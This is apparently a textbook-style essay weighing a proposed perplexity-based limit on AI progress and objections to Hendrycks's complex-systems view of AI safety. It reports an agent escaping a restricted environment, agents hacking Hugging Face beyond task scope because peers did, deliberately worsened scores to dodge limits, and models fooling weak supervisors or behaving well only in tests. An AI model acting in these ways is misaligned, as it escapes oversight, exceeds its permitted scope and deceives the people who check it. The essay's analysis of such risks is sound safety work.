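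Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, comes afterwards.

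Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in prediction is the central trend to watch. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. A limit on computing power, the more familiar idea, would miss those gains, but perplexity reflects them when they improve pretraining.

Altman and Brockman also address a systemic factor. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Under the proposal, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each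 limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on it, partly because loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

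| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, explains that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model as strong, at almost no cost. People usually game a measure by raising their score, but here they would only have to do badly on purpose, which is often easier.

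A limit on pretraining would also give laboratories a reason to work harder on reinforcement learning, much as Mexico City's drivers bought second cars. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk than pretraining of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. So the limit could make capabilities grow more slowly but make each model more dangerous. Under section 3.6, researchers should measure this kind of trade-off between risks.

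Outside evidence supports the first of Kaplan's objections, though it also suggests that a limit would have some effect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to them, especially if a limit left reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use as the only ways to improve.

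In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. But the scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a limit would now restrict something laboratories are doing. Mowshowitz adds that differences in training data and in how models divide text into tokens make scores hard to compare between companies, which is a problem for any common limit.

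Kaplan's argument is strongest against a limit based on loss alone, but by his account, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan wants to add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the figures. These measures would cover reinforcement learning, but laboratories could game some of them too. For example, a company could train its model to answer some questions wrongly to stay under a limit on test scores.

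Another option is to restrict the work laboratories do instead of the models they produce. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider limiting the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would then have a reason to relabel that work as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than count some capabilities work as harmless. A rule that counted everything a company does would be the hardest to evade, but it would prevent companies from using their spare computing power to improve safety. Capabilities externalities make the boundary hard to draw, because a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback is both safety work and capabilities work.

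A trial that followed Hendrycks's advice to start small would have companies report all of these measures to auditors for several generations of models before any limit took effect. This would show which measures agree, but not whether they stay reliable once companies have a reason to manipulate them. The figures that Kaplan and Ivanov use can't show this either, because they all come from a period when no company had a reason to make its loss look worse. A long trial could also delay the limit until it was too late to slow a burst of advances in training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Pachocki thinks such a burst could come as early as 2027.

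## Objections to the framing, and replies

The chapter's case for caution comes down to three premises:

1. AI systems and the societies that use them are complex systems.
2. Interventions in complex systems often do harm that nobody foresaw.
3. People can find or soften some of that harm by looking for it beforehand.

Hendrycks concludes that people should look before they act, and that they should prefer changes to systemic factors over repairs to single faults.

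None of the critics below responds to the chapter itself. The closest respond to two earlier works, the 2022 *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts and Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essay on why complex systems are hard to control. The others criticise ideas the chapter relies on, such as emergence and wicked problems, or question AI safety efforts in general.

### Complexity and ignorance

Hendrycks concedes that complexity can be "a feature of our understanding of the system", as it was with gases before physicists explained them. The first premise could therefore be called circular, because if a complex system is one that people understand badly, it is unsurprising that they struggle to control it. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay made roughly this objection and added that people rarely intervene only once, so they can see what the first attempt did and adjust the next.

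The practical advice still holds, because anyone planning a safety rule has to work with today's understanding. But calling a system "complex" adds little to a forecast. The useful predictions come from particular features of the system, above all adaptation. Companies, for example, will respond to a rule in whatever way suits them.

Steinhardt, who ran the lab where Hendrycks was a doctoral student, considers another objection, that the units of a neural network don't adapt on their own as people in a market do. He replies that groups of units might come to behave like agents, though this is speculative, and that a model is part of a larger system of users, companies and other models that clearly do adapt. In 2023 he granted that networks did not yet commonly resist change or develop their own goals, but he expected them to do both.

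There is now some evidence that AI agents influence one another. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Testing that agent alone would have missed its peers' influence. Großmann also describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He grants such studies do not show that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

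### Do new abilities really appear suddenly?

Hendrycks writes that large language models "spontaneously gain" abilities that smaller ones lack, such as three-digit arithmetic, and he warns that deception could appear in the same way. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score the models.

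They start with p, the probability that a model gets one token right, and suppose that it rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c > 0 and α < 0

Many tests count an answer as correct only if all L of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, which is only roughly true, then

chance of a correct answer = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

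| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of correct answers stays low and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model that is right 3% of the time will more often than not get none of 20 questions right.

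Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of correct answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

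Later research has shown that scoring is only part of the explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls to a threshold, and that the threshold remains even with continuous scores. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), one team found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and well-chosen scores reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity.

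The most detailed evidence comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size from different random starting points. They counted a task as learned if the model's top prediction for the next token was correct. They also tracked the probability the model gave the correct token, which could have risen gradually. On a task that involved repeating an earlier sequence, that probability stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model.

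The leap came at different times in different runs. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. The leap coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, they recovered most of the missing ability.

An ability can arrive abruptly in a single training run even if the average over many runs rises smoothly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) supports this with experiments in which the same task produced smooth or sudden scaling curves, depending on the random seed. The models were small and the tasks simple, though, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

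Hendrycks's warning about surprises depends on the outcome, but the first premise does not, because a system can be complex under his definition without changing suddenly. All-or-nothing scores can be the right ones for judging danger, since some harms are all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 70% of the time, it completes about 3% of attacks. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. Testers who count only completed attacks will get little warning of this danger, but scoring each step may let them see it coming.

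### Is "wicked problem" a useful category?

The planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber set out ten features of wicked problems in 1973. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos call the term "nothing more than a dramatic label". They find several of the ten features so vague that the term could cover every social problem or almost none. *What Is so Wicked About Wicked Problems?* argues that many problems policy analysts call wicked do not meet a strict definition.

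Arrhenius and Roussos also object to the picture of science behind the term. Rittel and Webber thought the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. Since then, economists such as Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee have used field experiments to study how to reduce poverty.

Hendrycks does not share that pessimism. He compares AI safety to drug development, where researchers run clinical trials because they cannot predict every side effect. He could drop the word "wicked" and keep nearly all of his advice, and a sliding scale of difficulty might serve him better. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the category and argue that a public problem is harder when the people involved are further apart in their ideas and interests. They recommend breaking such a problem into smaller questions that allow partial answers. The dispute over a perplexity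 limit, for example, could be split into how well loss tracks capability, which experiments can show, and how much risk is acceptable, which they can't settle.

A more serious objection is that Hendrycks lists uniqueness as a feature of every wicked problem, yet he teaches through examples about toads, football and heating subsidies. If each problem were completely unlike the others, these examples would hold no lessons for AI. They can still reveal mechanisms, since a subsidy worth more than the fuel encourages waste anywhere, but they cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

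### How often do interventions backfire?

Hendrycks chose most of his cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often interventions fail. He gives seven examples of trouble, and says that one of them, antibiotics, was not a failed intervention. Steinhardt's essay has the same weakness, and its examples came from GPT-4, which suggests that such examples are easy to produce. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of interventions drawn up before anyone knew the results.

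The idea of stable states does not fill the gap. It is speculative by Hendrycks's own account, and it can be made to fit opposite results. If drivers get around a ban, that can be explained afterwards by a restoring force, and if they switch to bicycles, by a change in the stable state, so the idea does not predict which will happen.

Hendrycks's three examples of successful interventions in complex systems matter more than their short treatment suggests. The World Health Organization launched an intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967, combining vaccination with close monitoring and containment of outbreaks. It declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Health warnings, smoking bans and help with quitting contributed to lower smoking rates in several countries, despite opposition from the tobacco industry. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that were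 destroying the ozone layer, which has reportedly begun to recover. Hendrycks points out that all three interventions took enormous effort over many years.

The ozone treaty fits poorly with Hendrycks's preference for changing underlying conditions, because it worked largely by prohibition. It also had a harmful second-order effect, because some replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase those down too. An intervention can therefore have an unwelcome side effect and still succeed, if people notice it and can correct it.

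The economist Albert Hirschman worried that people too readily claim that reforms will backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of arguments against reform and found three that recurred. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility argument is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Paying for rat tails fits the perversity argument, and a restoring force that undoes an intervention fits the futility argument.

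Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he noted that unintended effects can be welcome and that harmful ones often cancel only part of the benefit. He was especially scornful of a 1971 article by Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer models of society, who argued that social systems are counterintuitive and that programmes can have the opposite of their intended effect. Hirschman saw this appeal to complexity as a way of intimidating the reader.

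Hendrycks wants less competitive pressure on AI companies and advises campaigners for safety laws to persist, so he does not treat complexity as a reason for inaction. His opponents could still use his examples to argue for it. A company that dislikes a proposed rule can easily list ways it might backfire, so a fair check would ask the same questions about the company's preferred alternative, including having no rule.

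The second premise also claims more than the conclusion needs. A check is worth making if

q × d × L > c

Checking is worthwhile when q × d × L is greater than c, where q is the chance of serious unforeseen harm, d is the chance that the check would find and prevent it, L is the size of the harm and c is the cost of checking, including any delay. If q is 5%, d is 20% and the harm would cost £10 million, it is worth spending up to £100,000 on the check. So the check only needs to work sometimes, as long as d is not close to zero.

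### Can a check find what theory cannot?

Hendrycks says that theory cannot reveal everything a complex system will do, yet he asks people to think through the indirect effects of their plans. These positions are compatible if some effects are easier to foresee than others. Simple arithmetic would have exposed the flaw in Northern Ireland's heating subsidy, and Zhu Xi warned Mao about the sparrows. But such warnings look better in hindsight than they did at the time. Hendrycks does not count the warnings that proved wrong, so we can't estimate d from his cases.

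In *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni collects recent remarks on how efforts to reduce extreme risks from AI might backfire. He doubts that anyone can weigh these effects against the benefits precisely enough to judge an intervention good or bad on balance "without making an arbitrary call". He adds that people should also allow for harms and benefits they have not yet discovered.

Many of the remarks come from an October 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky says that even research on detecting AI systems that scheme against people could do harm, by drawing effort away from a better approach or creating a false sense of security. He also worries about two risks, AI systems taking over and the wrong people taking over, and says that "making one better can make the other worse". He was contrasting AI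 with global health and animal welfare, where he thinks it is clearer which direction is good. He was not advising people to stay out of AI, and he recommends a range of safety projects elsewhere in the interview.

Suppose a policy leaves only a few companies able to build the most advanced AI. It cuts the probability p of a catastrophic loss of control by a fifth, but adds one percentage point to the risk that a small group seizes power. If the two outcomes are equally bad and the risks simply add up,

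change in total risk = 0.01 − 0.2p

The policy reduces total risk if p is above 5% and increases it if p is below 5%. In another interview that DiGiovanni quotes, the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, says that well-informed people put the chance of losing control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. The policy lowers total risk by nine percentage points if the chance is 50%, but raises it by almost one if the chance is 0.1%.

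The effects of doing nothing are just as hard to add up, so this uncertainty does not favour inaction. A more modest check is still possible, which is to compare two versions of the same policy. If a safeguard halved the added risk of a power grab, the formula would become 0.005 − 0.2p, which is lower for every value of p, so people who disagree about p could all prefer that version. DiGiovanni could reply that the safeguard will also have unknown effects. One could assume that unknown harms and benefits roughly cancel out, but that looks like another arbitrary judgement. A check can therefore improve a policy's known effects without establishing that the policy does more good than harm.

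### Systemic changes and irreversible harm

Changes to systemic factors also have second-order effects, which may be larger because the changes reach further. Hendrycks wants to reduce competition between AI developers. In an interview that DiGiovanni also quotes, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that fewer companies could coordinate more easily and would be easier to regulate. But they would also hold a lot of power, and she thinks that small, very powerful groups have usually been bad for everyone else.

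It is also hard to tell whether a systemic change has worked. *SERI MATS*, a set of answers to exercises for an AI safety training programme, makes this criticism of *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The *SERI MATS* author agrees that safety culture probably matters, but finds that the case for putting it first rests mainly on the authority of one safety engineer, Nancy Leveson. A safety team's size and budget, for example, both shape the culture and result from it, so their effects are hard to separate.

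Others think the systems view should go further. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises laws that sort AI systems into risk categories, as the EU's AI Act does. In his example, a regulator requires audits of high-risk hiring software. Companies respond by splitting the decision among several programs, each too minor to count as high-risk. Every program complies, but the way they work together produces discrimination. Paz wants regulators to simulate a rule before adopting it, treat it as provisional and revise it as companies adapt.

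The mechanism is plausible, but the example is invented. Paz says the pattern occurs repeatedly but documents no case, so the argument does not show that risk categories do more harm than good. Provisional rules would provoke responses too. A company that expects a rule to change may put off complying and spend the time lobbying.

Revising a rule is a form of trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors and notice them. *SERI MATS* points out that *Pragmatic AI Safety* says too little about AI systems that behave well in tests while pursuing other goals. A small trial of such a system could look like a success. Großmann argues that a trial may also be too small to show rare failures. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would probably not appear in a trial of 10,000 uses, but it would cause about a thousand failures in a billion uses.

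Steinhardt offers a partial answer. Low doses of antibiotics let some bacteria survive and evolve resistance, and he thinks weak oversight could have a similar effect on AI. A model that first learns to fool careless supervisors may get better at it as supervision improves. He therefore recommends high-quality oversight from the beginning, which is compatible with Hendrycks's advice to start with small systems. He also suggests that developers consider not building some dangerous systems at all. But if only one company holds back, a less careful competitor may build the system instead.
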